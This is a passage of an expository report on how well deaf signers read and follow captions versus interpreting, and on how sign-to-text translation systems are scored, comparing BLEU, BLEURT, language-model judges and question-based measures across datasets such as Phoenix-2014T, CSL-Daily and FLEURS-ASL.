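Replacing such notices with interpreted broadcasts would not help everyone. An interviewee in *Access and communication for deaf individuals in Australian primary care* (2021) said that many deaf people could not follow either the captions or the interpreting on the news, that some of the signs were unfamiliar, and that the interpreter lagged behind. Neither the survey nor the interviews tested comprehension, so they cannot show how much more people would have understood from clear signing.

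### How well deaf adults read

A 2000 study by Carol Traxler found that deaf students' median score for reading comprehension on a US school achievement test was grade 3.9. In an interview with Hands & Voices, an organisation for families of deaf children, Marschark said this study was the source of the common claim that deaf students leave school reading at a fourth-grade level, roughly that of a nine- or ten-year-old. Half the students scored above the median, so the figure was not a ceiling, and it did not describe deaf adults in general.

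The sample was not typical of all deaf students either. Researchers at Gallaudet University collected much of the older test data, and Mitchell's *Academic Achievement of Deaf Students* explains that their samples included too many students with severe hearing loss or from special schools. *Reading Achievement of Deaf Students*, by Mayer, Trezek and Hancock, questions whether the figure still applies now that hospitals screen newborns' hearing and hearing technology has improved. *Longitudinal Models of Reading and Mathematics Achievement* found that deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils kept building their skills through the elementary grades and did not necessarily plateau then.

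Scott, Henner and colleagues (2025) also object to how researchers use the figure. *Tales of a fourth-grade nothingburger* examined 14 articles that cited the figure between 2013 and 2023. Most compared deaf students unfavourably with hearing ones and rarely questioned whether the comparison was valid. The director of the US National Deaf Center, writing for the testing organisation NWEA, adds that low expectations lead schools to challenge deaf students less. These are good reasons to stop quoting the figure, but the gap between deaf and hearing readers remains.

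More recent measurements of signers' English reading show a smaller gap with hearing people and wide variation among signers. In *Predictors of health literacy among Deaf American Sign Language users*, McKee, Plegue and colleagues (2025) tested 408 Deaf signers aged 18 and over in three US cities between 2017 and 2020. The signers read at an average grade level of 7.7, compared with 9.4 for the hearing participants. The signers' standard deviation was 3.5 grades, so if their scores followed a bell curve, about three in ten read better than the average hearing participant. The two groups did equally well on a nonverbal reasoning test.

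This average is not directly comparable with the older one, because McKee's team tested how quickly people recognise words. Participants had three minutes to draw lines between words run together, as in "lightwhatpinkplant". Someone could do well on this test yet fail to follow a long paragraph. Test results for school pupils are still a concern. In *English Literacy Outcomes in Sign Bilingual Programs*, Mayer and Trezek found only three studies, covering 127 deaf students, that reported how well pupils learned to read and write in schools using both a sign language and a written one. Most of the pupils scored below the average range in reading comprehension, though results varied widely.

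Schotter, Milligan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the visual and linguistic sources of reading efficiency*, tracked the eye movements of 50 deaf signers and 109 hearing people as they read single sentences. The signers averaged 325 words a minute and the hearing readers 261, with no difference in comprehension. Signers who could take in words further from where they were looking read faster, and this link was stronger than among hearing readers. Schotter's team think experience watching signing may be responsible, because signers look at a person's face while taking in language from the hands.

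The team recruited proficient readers, who had started learning ASL at 16 months on average, so these results show what is possible rather than what is typical. Still, a preference for signing doesn't imply that a person reads badly. In *Reading skill modulates the effect of parafoveal distractors on foveal lexical decision*, which divided 40 deaf college students by reading score, 18 of the 21 stronger readers and 17 of the 19 weaker ones preferred sign language.

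### Late access to a first language

One important cause of weak reading is late or restricted access to any language. A deaf baby who cannot hear speech clearly and whose parents do not sign may spend the first years with very little language. McKee and colleagues write that most deaf infants and toddlers in the United States go through such a period, at least for their first couple of years. At school, the child must learn to read English while still acquiring the vocabulary and grammar that hearing classmates already have.

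Deaf people can also miss information at home. They use the term "dinner table syndrome" for watching relatives talk without being able to follow the conversation. Hearing children learn a lot from these conversations, such as which illnesses run in the family and what adults do about them. A deaf adult who missed them may be able to read every word in a health leaflet but lack the background knowledge to understand it.

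Signing does not seem to cause weak reading. Schotter's team cite research in which deaf signers understood written text better than deaf people who do not sign, and more skilled signers also read better. But people who learned to sign late may have trouble with signing too. McKee's team asked Deaf participants to repeat 20 signed sentences, and on average they got only about six right. The task is demanding because a single mistake makes a sentence count as wrong, but the scores varied considerably. Participants with higher scores were more likely to pass a health literacy test, even though its questions were in ASL. Better readers were also more likely to pass.

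This may explain part of the classroom results. At RIT, in the lectures with slides, and at the Australian school, better readers generally learned more in every condition, including signing alone. Marschark and colleagues take this to mean that reading scores partly reflect general academic ability, and that students have difficulty understanding language generally rather than print specifically. A student who has trouble with both text and signing will score about the same with either. Someone who signs fluently but reads poorly should benefit much more from signing, but few such people took part in the college experiments.

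### Speed, attention, tone and turns

Captions move at the speaker's pace. At an ordinary speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, the readers in Schotter's study would have time to spare, but a slower reader who stops at an unfamiliar word may lose the next sentence. C-Print reduces this difficulty by leaving words out. Its transcript of one RIT lecture had 1,531 words, while the CART transcript had 2,853. C-Print also kept about 16 lines on the screen, so students could look back, whereas television captions usually show only a few. Automatic captions are closer to CART, since the software is designed to transcribe every word. C-Print's good results therefore overstate what automatic captions can do, even without recognition errors.

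Students also can't read captions and look at other visual material at the same time. A hearing student can study a diagram while listening to the explanation, but a deaf student has to read the explanation and then look up at the diagram, by which time the lecturer may have moved on. One student quoted in RIT's *C-Print® Tablet Research* (2010), describing the benefit of a tablet that put captions and graphics on the same screen, said deaf students "waste most of our time" on the interpreter or the text before looking up at the board.

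Following an interpreter also takes attention, so this is not a reason to prefer signing to text, but it does help explain why having both can lower scores. In the RIT lecture without slides, students who had an interpreter on the wall and text on a laptop said they found it hard to decide which to watch. Putting the two closer together may help, but the students in Almalhy's experiment had both on one screen and still did worse than with either alone.

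Text also loses the tone that an interpreter can convey. "That's just great" can be praise or sarcasm, and a doctor's "probably" can sound confident or worried. A caption reader has to infer the tone from the words and, if there is time to look, the speaker's expression. Multiple-choice questions about soil mechanics are unlikely to reveal this loss.

The most basic limitation of captions is that they work in only one direction, whereas an interpreter also voices the student's questions. With captions, a student who does not use speech must type, find someone to speak for them or keep quiet. Delay also makes it harder to join in, because hearing classmates may answer a question before the deaf student has finished reading it. MSU Billings, a US university, tells lecturers in its *Speech to Text Policies and Procedures* to allow extra time after asking a question, whether the student has captions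 or an interpreter.

Experiments with recorded lectures don't test interaction, because viewers can't ask questions. Their results support the use of text for receiving information, but provide little evidence about how well it works in a medical appointment or a job interview, where the signer needs to explain, object and ask for clarification.

### A fairer test

Marschark's team chose interpreters and text operators whom managers had recommended as outstanding. This made the comparison fair, but an ordinary classroom may have neither a good interpreter nor good captions. Pavani and Leonetti cite US research in which about 60% of the classroom interpreters evaluated lacked the skills to give signing students full access. The quality of each service could easily determine whether students understand more from captions or signing. An experiment with one interpreter cannot separate the effect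 of signing on comprehension from the effect of the interpreter's skill.

Written tests may also favour captions over signing. Someone who understood the signing may get a question wrong because of its English, and someone who read the captions may recognise a word without knowing what it means. Earlier experiments by Marschark and others used signed tests, and deaf college students still learned less than hearing ones, so the language of the test does not explain that gap. But those experiments compared different forms of interpreting, so they did not establish whether signed tests would change the ranking of signing and text.

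In a fairer test, researchers would recruit signers both in and outside colleges, including people who learned to sign late or rarely read, and would measure everyone's reading and signing beforehand. They could use short messages with practical consequences, such as how to take a medicine or where to go in a flood. A Deaf presenter would sign each message, several interpreters would interpret it, and the team would prepare both automatic captions and a corrected version. Comparing the two sets of captions would separate recognition errors from difficulty with reading. Each participant would see every format, with a different message each time.

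A Deaf signer would then ask the questions on video, and participants would answer in sign. Fluent signers who did not know which format each participant had seen would score the answers against a list of points. Researchers have already used signed questions and signed answers. McKee's team used ASL to ask health literacy questions about a nutrition label. In one of the studies Pavani and Leonetti review, Gentry and colleagues had 25 deaf adolescents retell stories in sign. Adding pictures to printed stories improved the retelling more clearly than adding signing did, but the adolescents never saw a story in sign alone.

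Signed questions could bias the results the other way. Some signs resemble what they mean, so a question might give away its answer. A participant could also copy signs from the message without understanding them. Practical tasks, such as counting out the right number of tablets or pointing to the safe route on a map, would reduce this bias. A few participants should attempt the tasks without seeing the message, to show how much people can guess or already know. At least one task should require the participant to ask a follow-up question, and the researchers should record whether the answer came in a form the participant understood.

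The researchers would also need enough participants to report results separately by reading level and by age of first access to language. Average comprehension could be the same for captions and signing even if strong readers did better with captions and weak readers did much better with signing. A hospital that relied on that average might give captions to a patient who needed an interpreter.

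## Experiments on the scores used for sign-to-text translation

BLEU-4, the most common score for sign-to-text systems, comes from research published in 2002 on translation between written languages. It compares the system's output only with the reference translation, not with the video.

### The BLEU-4 formula

BLEU-4 depends on how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, the program divides the number of matches by the number of sequences of that length in the output. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. (A word that the output repeats can match only as often as it occurs in the reference.) The program then combines them:

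BLEU-4 = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, prevents a system from scoring well by producing only a few safe words. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. For shorter output, it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output.

Suppose the reference is "It will rain in the north tomorrow" and a system produces "It will snow in the north tomorrow". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six pairs, two of the five three-word sequences and one of the four four-word sequences ("in the north tomorrow"). The lengths are equal, so BP is 1:

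BLEU-4 = 100 × (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 49

Another system produces "Tomorrow expect rain up north", which is correct. Three of its five words match, but none of its word pairs do, so p₂ is 0 and the whole score is 0. Developers often use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small fractions. One common method would give this sentence about 9, still far below the wrong forecast's score.

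Published scores are less erratic because developers add up the matches over a whole test set before applying the formula. But a wrong sentence in the expected words still adds far more to the total than a correct sentence in unexpected words.

### BLEURT and language models as judges

BLEURT, introduced in 2020, replaces BLEU's counting with a trained language model. Its developers trained it on pairs of sentences and people's ratings of how well one sentence conveyed the meaning of the other. It gives a new pair a score that is usually between 0 and 1. This should fix BLEU's main fault, because "expect rain" and "it will rain" can get a high score even though they share no two consecutive words. However, the ratings came from translations between written languages, and BLEURT also ignores the video.

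*A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, October 2025) tested how these scores respond to rewording. The researchers ran four sign-to-text systems on Phoenix-2014T, a test set of German weather forecasts, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the output. They scored both versions with six methods: BLEU, two other measures of matching text (chrF and ROUGE), BLEURT, and two in which a large language model rates the translation (GEMBA and G-Eval).

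| System | BLEU, original | BLEU, reworded | BLEURT, original | BLEURT, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 | 12.7 | 0.597 | 0.604 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 | 10.0 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.558 |
| Signformer | 14.8 | 5.7 | 0.425 | 0.452 |

BLEU fell by more than half for every system, while BLEURT rose slightly. GPT-4o-mini had no access to the videos, so it could not have recovered anything the systems had missed. The most likely explanation for the rise is that BLEURT gives smoother German a higher score. Most of the ratings by language models also rose, and Yazdani and colleagues suspect that these models favour text written by a language model.

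The choice of score also affected the ranking. SEM-SLT scored slightly higher than SpaMo on BLEU, though the gap was within the margin of error. SpaMo scored clearly higher on BLEURT and both kinds of language-model rating. Scoring against eleven versions of each reference instead of one raised BLEU for all four systems, but it requires producing the extra versions.

The team also used a language model to sort each system's 642 translations by how much of their content was invented, a fault known as hallucination. It classed 177 of Signformer's translations as completely invented, compared with 24 of TwoStream-SLT's. BLEU, BLEURT and GEMBA all fell as hallucination increased, so each partly reflects it. BLEURT and GEMBA fell less steeply, and the team thinks they may rate fluent invented sentences too highly. In one example, the reference says that the weather will gradually calm down over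 the weekend. SpaMo's translation predicted widespread calm and "quite dry winter weather". GEMBA rated this translation 65 out of 100 and a paraphrase with the same invented detail 85. In most such cases the rating did not rise, but a reliable score should hardly ever rise when a paraphrase keeps the invented detail.

Nobody who knows German Sign Language rated the translations in this study. One language model labeled content as invented and others rated the quality, so the results show how much the scores disagree but not which is right.

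### Covering the hands and face

Another way to test a score is to damage the video and see how far the score falls. In *Beyond BLEU* (September 2026), Ranum, Fish and colleagues did this with six existing systems, five of them gloss-free and one (SingleStream) trained with glosses. They first ran the systems on Phoenix-2014T and on CSL-Daily, a collection of everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language. They then reran them with the signer's hands, face or both covered in every frame, with the frames shuffled, or with the visual information replaced by random noise.

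With noise, no system scored more than 1.2 BLEU-4 points. But with the hands covered, three of the gloss-free systems kept 80–83% of their original score on Phoenix-2014T. With the face covered, the six systems kept 53–68% of theirs. With both covered, the gloss-free systems still averaged about 7.3 points, roughly a third of their score on the intact videos.

On those intact videos, the best of the six systems scored only 2.5 BLEU-4 points higher than the worst. A new system that beats an old one by a point or two may therefore be better at reading signs or better at producing typical weather forecasts, and the BLEU-4 score doesn't show which.

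Ranum and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the 7.3 points as what a model scores "while reading none of the signing". The arms stayed in view, and the masks followed the outline of each hand, which could leave the handshape visible as a silhouette. When the team repeated the test with rectangular boxes, the systems lost roughly another ten percentage points of their original scores, though the overall pattern did not change. Even a box shows where the hand is and how it moves. The noise test is a better estimate of what the systems can score with no signing at all, and by that estimate most of the 7.3 points came from something in the masked video, even though it would make little sense to a signer.

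The team also calculated how much each type of word contributed to the score. They divided the credit for each matching sequence equally among its words, then added up the credit by word type. On average, 37% of BLEU-4 came from function words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which is about 8 points on Phoenix-2014T. A system can produce many of these words without any signing to translate, because there are so few to choose from. Just 74 make up about a third of the Phoenix-2014T test text. When noise replaced the signing, the systems still produced 69% as many correct function words as before on Phoenix-2014T and 78% as many on CSL-Daily, but only 7–16% as many correct content words.

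Ranum and colleagues also argue that signing seldom contains these words. The written references for Phoenix-2014T contain 1,155 prepositions, while the glosses contain 57. This is weaker evidence than the noise test, because a signer who places the rain in the upper part of an imaginary map has expressed "in the north" even if the gloss has no preposition. The team acknowledges that glosses are only a first approximation of the signing.

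### A score based on questions

As an alternative to BLEU-4, Ranum and colleagues propose a kind of comprehension test. An openly available language model, Qwen2.5-32B, carries out every step:

1. From the reference translation, it lists the pieces of information, such as who did what, where, when, how many, and whether anything is negated.
2. For each piece it writes multiple-choice questions, with one correct answer, four plausible wrong ones and the option "not stated".
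3. It filters the questions. It must answer each one correctly when it has the reference, and must fail when it has no text, since otherwise general knowledge would be enough. It also rejects questions with more than one correct answer.
4. It answers the remaining questions using only the system's translation. The score is the percentage it gets right.

The reference "It will rain in the north tomorrow" might produce three questions, about the weather, the place and the time. "Tomorrow expect rain up north" answers all three correctly and scores 100%. "It will snow in the north tomorrow" answers only two correctly and scores 67%. The scores rank the two translations correctly, but 67% is high for a translation that gets the weather wrong. In practice the method produced about nine questions per sentence for Phoenix-2014T and seven for CSL-Daily.

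Most of the validation used written text in spoken languages, for which human translations and ratings already existed. One test measured how well each score tolerates rewording. The team took several human translations of the same sentence, calculated how far their scores exceeded those of unrelated sentences, and divided this by how much the translations' scores varied. A higher ratio is better. In one collection the ratio was 12.5 for the question score and 2.1 for BLEU-4, and in another it was 23.0 and 3.1.

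For pairs of film subtitles in six languages, the correlation with people's similarity ratings was 0.55 for the question score and 0.28 for BLEU-4. Another test used pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words. Some pairs have the same meaning, while others differ in meaning, for instance because two names are swapped. Given one random pair of each kind, the question score was higher for the true paraphrase 83% of the time, and BLEU-4 was higher 61% of the time (chance is 50%). The question score also agreed with human rankings of text translation systems about as well as BLEU-4 or better in nearly every year tested, but most of these differences were within the margin of error.

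One person checked a sample of 200 questions and found 96% usable. The same person also checked 50 answers that a language model chose based on real sign-to-text output, and agreed with the model on 46. In the other four, the model picked an answer where the person thought the translation did not contain one, so the score is slightly too high. No signers watched the videos or rated the translations, so it is unknown how closely the percentages match a signer's view of what the system got right.

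### How the ranking changed

The table gives both scores for the six systems, using the same output for each.

| System | Phoenix-2014T, BLEU-4 | Phoenix-2014T, questions | CSL-Daily, BLEU-4 | CSL-Daily, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream (trained with glosses) | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2% | 12.0 | 27.1% |
| Fla-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0% | 16.9 | 41.2% |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 21.2% |
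| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5% | 10.9 | 22.7% |
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6% | 7.0 | 11.6% |

On Phoenix-2014T, Fla-LLM rose from last place on BLEU-4 to third on the questions, and no other system moved by more than one place. The gaps between systems changed more than their order. SingleStream was slightly behind CiCo on BLEU-4 but led by 9.3 points on the questions. The five gloss-free systems were too close together to separate. On CSL-Daily, both scores ranked the systems in the same order, and SingleStream led clearly on both.

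SingleStream's lead is only limited evidence in favor of glosses, because it was the only system of its kind in the comparison and the questions mostly concern nouns, adjectives and numbers, which glosses record fairly well. The result does not show that SingleStream is any better at facial grammar or the use of space, which glosses largely leave out.

The ranking changed much more when the team compared its results with the BLEU-4 scores in the original papers. C2RL's published score on Phoenix-2014T was 26.8, but the team's rerun of a released version scored 21.2, which moved it from second place to fifth on BLEU-4 alone. Differences in how research groups prepare data and train systems can change a score by more than the improvements they report.

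The question score also depends less than BLEU-4 on whether a test sentence resembles the training data. Thirty-one of the Phoenix-2014T references occur word for word in the training set. BLEU-4 averaged 52.5 on these and 21.4 on the others, while the question score averaged 79.7% and 57.1%.

When the team repeated the masking test with questions, covering the hands left 4–16% of the original score on CSL-Daily and 64–80% on Phoenix-2014T. Ranum and colleagues suspect that the Phoenix-2014T score stayed higher because its weather forecasts cover a narrow subject. Mouthing could also be part of the explanation, since the Phoenix-2014T score fell to 16–35% when the mask covered the face as well.

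The method's main weakness is that all the questions come from the written reference. If the reference omits something the signer expressed, no question will cover it. On Phoenix-2014T, the reference is the German forecast that the interpreter was translating, so a faithful translation of the signing can lose marks for details the interpreter omitted. The questions also cannot detect additions. "It will rain in the north tomorrow and the motorways will close" would score 100% because no question covers motorways, whereas BLEU-4 would fall slightly because of the extra words.

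### SLU-2K

*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, June 2026) provides a fixed set of 2,350 questions that any developer can use with the same two test sets. The questions cover seven categories, including numbers, places, times and actions. The language model DeepSeek-Chat-V3.2 wrote each question from a reference translation and then tried to answer it without the reference. If it succeeded, it wrote harder wrong answers and tried again, and the team discarded any question that was still too easy. The team kept a question only if a second language model, GPT-5.1, also failed to answer it without the reference and DeepSeek answered it correctly with the reference. Twenty people checked more than a fifth of the questions and gave them average ratings of 4.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

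The team used the questions to compare two gloss-free systems, MMSTL and SpaMo, on Phoenix-2014T. MMSTL's published BLEU-4 score was 25.7 and SpaMo's was 24.3, a difference of 1.4 points. MMSTL's translations contained the right answer to 75.2% of the questions and SpaMo's to 68.5%, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The two measures use different scales, so these differences exaggerate the contrast. In relative terms, MMSTL scored about 6% higher on BLEU-4 and 10% higher on the questions.

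The results by category are more useful, since BLEU-4 doesn't provide such a breakdown. SpaMo got 79% of the questions about time right, but only 67% of those about numbers and 59% of those about places. On CSL-Daily, MMSTL answered 57% of all questions correctly, but only 25% of those about numbers. A system that often gets numbers wrong would be risky at a pharmacy counter, where patients need to know how many tablets to take.

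Testa and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models not trained specifically for these test sets, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. With their translations, between 5.5% and 7.4% of answers were correct. The team describes this as chance level, but guessing among five options would give 20%. The difference probably arises because the team kept only questions that DeepSeek got wrong without the reference, and DeepSeek also answers the questions in the final test. When a translation contains nothing useful, DeepSeek is likely to repeat its wrong guess. Scores near 6% therefore mean that the translation conveyed almost nothing, and a system that scores 20% is doing better than it seems.

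### Translations that hardly depend on the video

BLEU, BLEURT and the question scores all need a reference, which exists only in a test. A signer who uses an app has none. Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing*, looked for signs of invented output that do not require one. A translation model produces text piece by piece and gives each possible next word a probability. The team calculated these probabilities with the correct video, with no video and with the wrong video. One of their measures for each word is the margin:

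margin = log p(word, given the correct video) − log p(word, given no video or the wrong one)

The second term uses whichever of the two probabilities is higher. Suppose "snow" has a probability of 0.30 with the correct video and 0.28 without it. The margin is about 0.07, so the model would probably have written "snow" whatever the signer did. If the probability without the video were 0.02, the margin would be about 2.7, and the signing would have made a substantial difference to the word's probability. The team combined this margin with other signals, such as how much removing the video changes the model's internal state, into one reliability score for each sentence.

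The score, which measures how much a translation depends on the video, was tested with a gloss-free system, SpaMo, and a gloss-based one, TwoStream-SLT, on Phoenix-2014T and CSL-Daily. Translations that depended less on the video tended to contain more invented content. The rank correlations were moderate, at −0.59 and −0.68 for SpaMo and −0.40 and −0.43 for TwoStream-SLT, and may slightly overstate the relationship because the score had been tuned to predict invented content. The model's own uncertainty about its words predicted invented content about as well as the score for SpaMo, but clearly worse for TwoStream-SLT. Combining the score with the model's uncertainty worked best in every case.

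SpaMo invented more than TwoStream-SLT and made less use of the video. To show this, researchers forced both systems to begin translating a weather forecast with the German words for "from the". SpaMo continued with a fluent sentence, unrelated to the signing, about rain or snow easing in the Alps from the afternoon. TwoStream-SLT broke off the phrase and returned to the actual forecast, which was about a strong low over the North Sea that would bring snow.

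A developer could build such a check into an app, which might prompt the signer to repeat a sentence when the translation hardly depends on the video. This would not catch every error, because a model can fully use the video and still confuse two similar signs.

### Where text scores are still useful

Developers have good reasons to keep using BLEU-4 while they build a model, since a program can calculate it in seconds and it gives the same result every time. Ranum and colleagues' question method takes about 24 minutes on one graphics card to prepare a test set, then two or three minutes for each system, and its results vary by a few tenths of a point when the questions change. People are far slower. In a 2022 translation campaign, trained interpreters took an average of 45 minutes to rate 100 sentences, which is too slow for a research group that wants to compare twenty versions of a model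 in a morning.

Text scores are also reliable when the gap between systems is large. On CSL-Daily, where BLEU-4 scores ranged from 7.0 to 28.2, BLEU-4 put the six systems in the same order as the questions. On Phoenix-2014T, Signformer came last of four systems on nearly every measure that Yazdani and colleagues used, and by a wide margin on BLEU.

The scores are unreliable when the differences are small, when the systems phrase things differently, or when the numbers come from separate papers. They also reveal little about rare but serious errors. If a system translates "The train will not stop at York today" as "The train will stop at York today", the sentence gets a BLEU-4 score of about 52, roughly double the average for a good system on Phoenix-2014T. Fixing every error of this kind might raise the overall score by a fraction of a point.

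BLEURT and question scores reduce the problem with phrasing, so it makes sense to report one alongside BLEU-4. Both still depend on a written reference, and none of these experiments compared them with the judgement of people who had watched the signing.

### Ratings by interpreters at WMT-SLT

*Findings of the First WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT22)* (Müller, Ebling and colleagues, 2022) describes the first sign language competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions between systems. Seven teams, including one that provided a baseline, submitted systems that translated news from Swiss German Sign Language into German. The organisers hired four interpreters who knew both languages and were native speakers of German. The interpreters watched each clip, read a translation of it and scored the translation from 0 to 100, without knowing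 which system had produced it. The organisers mixed in human translations for comparison.

The human translations averaged 87, while the best system averaged 2. Even on the easier half of the test, which came from an online channel with deaf presenters, the best system averaged only 3.8. On television news with a hearing interpreter, it averaged less than 0.4. The systems got little right except short stock phrases such as "Bis nächste Woche" ("Until next week"), and Müller and colleagues concluded that the translations were not usable in practice. The organisers ran the competition again in 2023 with three interpreters and more training data. The best system averaged 0.7 and the human translations 84, although the test material partly differed from the first competition's.

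No system in the 2022 competition reached a BLEU-4 score of 1 for general news, at a time when developers were reporting scores above 20 for the weather forecasts in Phoenix-2014T. Newer systems may do much better on the same news material.

The interpreters' 2022 ratings correlated more strongly with BLEU (0.51) than with BLEURT (0.31). This is surprising, given how badly BLEU handles rewording, but it is weak evidence in BLEU's favour because a correlation of 0.51 across seven systems could easily arise by chance. Müller and colleagues suggest that counting matches worked better because the few correct translations were short and nearly identical to the reference. BLEURT might well correlate better with human ratings in a competition between good systems, which express the same content in different ways.

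The organisers do not report any Deaf raters in either year, and the interpreters were apparently all hearing. Interpreters can judge well whether the German makes sense and roughly matches the signing. But they usually learned to sign as a second language, and may miss details that a Deaf signer would notice, such as a facial expression that turns a statement into a condition. A Deaf signer might also be stricter about an error that attributes to the signer something they did not say. Müller and colleagues propose Deaf evaluators for translation in the other direction, from text into signing. Deaf signers with a good command of German had already corrected the timing of the subtitles in part of the training data, and they could have rated the German translations too.

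## What the test sets and research papers leave out

Ranum and colleagues describe Phoenix-2014T as the most commonly used dataset for sign-to-text translation. Its 8,257 videos, about ten and a half hours in total, show nine interpreters signing German weather forecasts. CSL-Daily has 20,654 videos of everyday phrases in Chinese Sign Language, which ten signers recorded in a laboratory. A system could therefore score highest on both datasets without having processed a conversation.

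The table compares these two with other well-known collections. Most of the signer counts come from *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 datasets in 35 sign languages.

| Collection | Signers | Subject | Origin of the signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix-2014T (German Sign Language) | 9 interpreters | Weather | Interpretation of spoken forecasts |
| BOBSL (BSL) | 39 interpreters | BBC programmes | Interpretation of spoken programmes |
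| CSL-Daily (Chinese Sign Language) | 10 | Everyday life | Set phrases, recorded in a laboratory |
| How2Sign (ASL) | 11, some of them hearing interpreters | Instructions | Translation of spoken how-to videos |
| OpenASL (ASL) | About 220 | General | Online videos |
| FLEURS-ASL (ASL) | 5 Deaf interpreters | Short web articles | Prepared translation of written English |

Narrow subject matter seems to make a test easier. The best BLEU scores that Ni and colleagues list are about 29 for Phoenix-2014T, 26 for CSL-Daily and 15.5 for How2Sign, whose instructional videos cover a much wider range of topics. Scores from different test sets are not strictly comparable, because the reference translations differ as well. But Ni and colleagues also attribute the high Phoenix-2014T scores to that test set's single topic and small number of signers.

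Phoenix-2014T remains popular largely because anyone can download it, whereas CSL-Daily and BOBSL require a signed agreement. YouTube-ASL, a collection of about 1,000 hours from more than 2,500 signers, supplies only links to its videos, and a link stops working when the owner deletes the video. Ranum and colleagues chose Phoenix-2014T and CSL-Daily because their analysis required glosses, which no other translation test sets include.

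### Signing that began as speech

An interpreter on live television has to listen to one sentence while signing another, with little time to plan. Some details get lost, and the signing may follow the order of the spoken words more closely than a Deaf person's would. Most interpreters are hearing people. Desai and colleagues cite research in which Deaf viewers had trouble understanding the interpreters in some of the broadcasts that developers use to train and test software.

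How2Sign has similar problems. Its signers, a mix of hearing interpreters and Deaf people, watched each instructional video once and then translated it live (Tanzer, 2024, *FLEURS-ASL*). Translation quality varies a good deal from signer to signer. Half the clips last 5.3 seconds or less, and Tanzer argues that even human signers often cannot understand such short clips out of context.

When two Deaf friends talk, they interrupt each other, point to locations they assigned to people several minutes earlier, and leave out what the other already knows. A test set made from interpreted speech, where the signing follows spoken sentences, contains little of this. Desai and colleagues worry that signers will change how they sign to suit software trained on interpreters. Desai and colleagues do not measure how much accuracy a system loses between interpreted signing and conversation, so the size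 of the problem is unknown.

### How ASL joined the multilingual tests

Researchers who work on written and spoken languages use common test sets that cover many languages. FLORES contains the same sentences in some 200 written languages, and FLEURS extends it to speech in 102. Because the content is the same in every language, developers can see which languages a system handles poorly. But until 2024, neither test set included a sign language.

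Tanzer, a researcher at Google, added ASL to the FLORES test set by having five Certified Deaf Interpreters translate sentences from it. Certified Deaf Interpreters are deaf or hard-of-hearing people with native or near-native signing and a professional qualification. Much of their usual work is turning a hearing interpreter's ASL into more natural ASL, so Tanzer had to find people who could also translate from written English. The Deaf Professional Arts Network, a Deaf-led media organisation, recruited four of the five.

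The interpreters were expected to spend five to six hours preparing for each hour of recorded signing. Tanzer asked them to sign as they would to another signer with a similar background and not to add explanations. Where the English had "he", they were told to point, as though the viewer already knew who it was. Tanzer, a proficient but non-native signer, then checked the recordings and asked the two fastest interpreters to redo passages with missing details. Correcting a signed translation takes more work than correcting a written one, because one mistake can mean recording the whole video again.

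The finished set has 1,749 sentences and lasts about seven and a half hours. The signing is better prepared than live interpreting, but it is still translated from English. The interpreters had to keep the sentences in their original order, so they could not rearrange a story as they might have in their own ASL. The articles are monologues, mostly in the third person, with little vocabulary specific to Deaf life.

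### One Deaf translator and 40 sentences

To find out how well a person would score, Tanzer recruited one native Deaf signer with professional experience in sign language education. The signer translated 40 ASL sentences back into English, eight from each interpreter, and could replay the videos or slow them down. The translations scored 13.0 BLEU and 64.6 BLEURT (BLEURT's usual 0-to-1 score multiplied by 100).

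Many of the translations were good despite a BLEU score of 13, which would look poor on Phoenix-2014T, where weaker systems score higher. In one reference, a television writer "worked on shows such as" Taxi and Cheers, while the translation was "they worked in shows like". The meaning is almost the same, but few of the word sequences match. The interpreters had pointed instead of specifying a gender, so the translator had little basis for choosing "he" over "they".

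Other differences were real mistakes. The translator read 6,500 as 2,500 because the angle of the interpreter's hand hid some of the fingers. In one clip, the translator wrote that American troops were going to Syria when they were leaving. The translator corrected this after seeing the whole article, but still wrote that a hostage crisis in Iran was in Iraq. The BLEU score for whole articles was 13.5, hardly higher than for single sentences, even though context had cleared up some serious errors.

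Tanzer also gives separate scores for each interpreter and notes on how they signed. The last column shows how Tanzer's own translation model did without training on FLEURS-ASL.

| Interpreter | Signing style | Translator, BLEU | Translator, BLEURT | Model, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer to English | 12.1 | 63.4 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Freely restructured | 9.0 | 60.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Freely restructured, slowest | 6.5 | 63.1 | 4.3 |
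| 3 | Closer to English, fastest | 16.1 | 68.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | Closer to English, left-handed | 21.7 | 67.6 | 4.7 |

Both the Deaf translator and the model got their lowest BLEU scores on the two interpreters who departed most from English sentence structure. With eight sentences per interpreter, the translator's scores could easily have come out differently. But the pattern makes sense, because English-like signing is more likely to lead a translator back to the original English words. Tanzer thinks the differences reflect the depth of the translation and the amount of fingerspelling rather than translation quality. If so, BLEU penalises a system for being tested on signing that is less like English, which is probably closer to how many Deaf people sign among themselves.

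The human score is therefore a poor target. Tanzer cites an earlier human baseline on How2Sign of about 19.8 BLEU and 56.6 BLEURT, so people did better there than on FLEURS-ASL by one measure and worse by the other. SiliconANGLE reports that Google DeepMind's SL2T system scored 70 BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL, but beating one person's score on 40 sentences does not show that it translates better than Deaf people do.

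### Tests of general-purpose models

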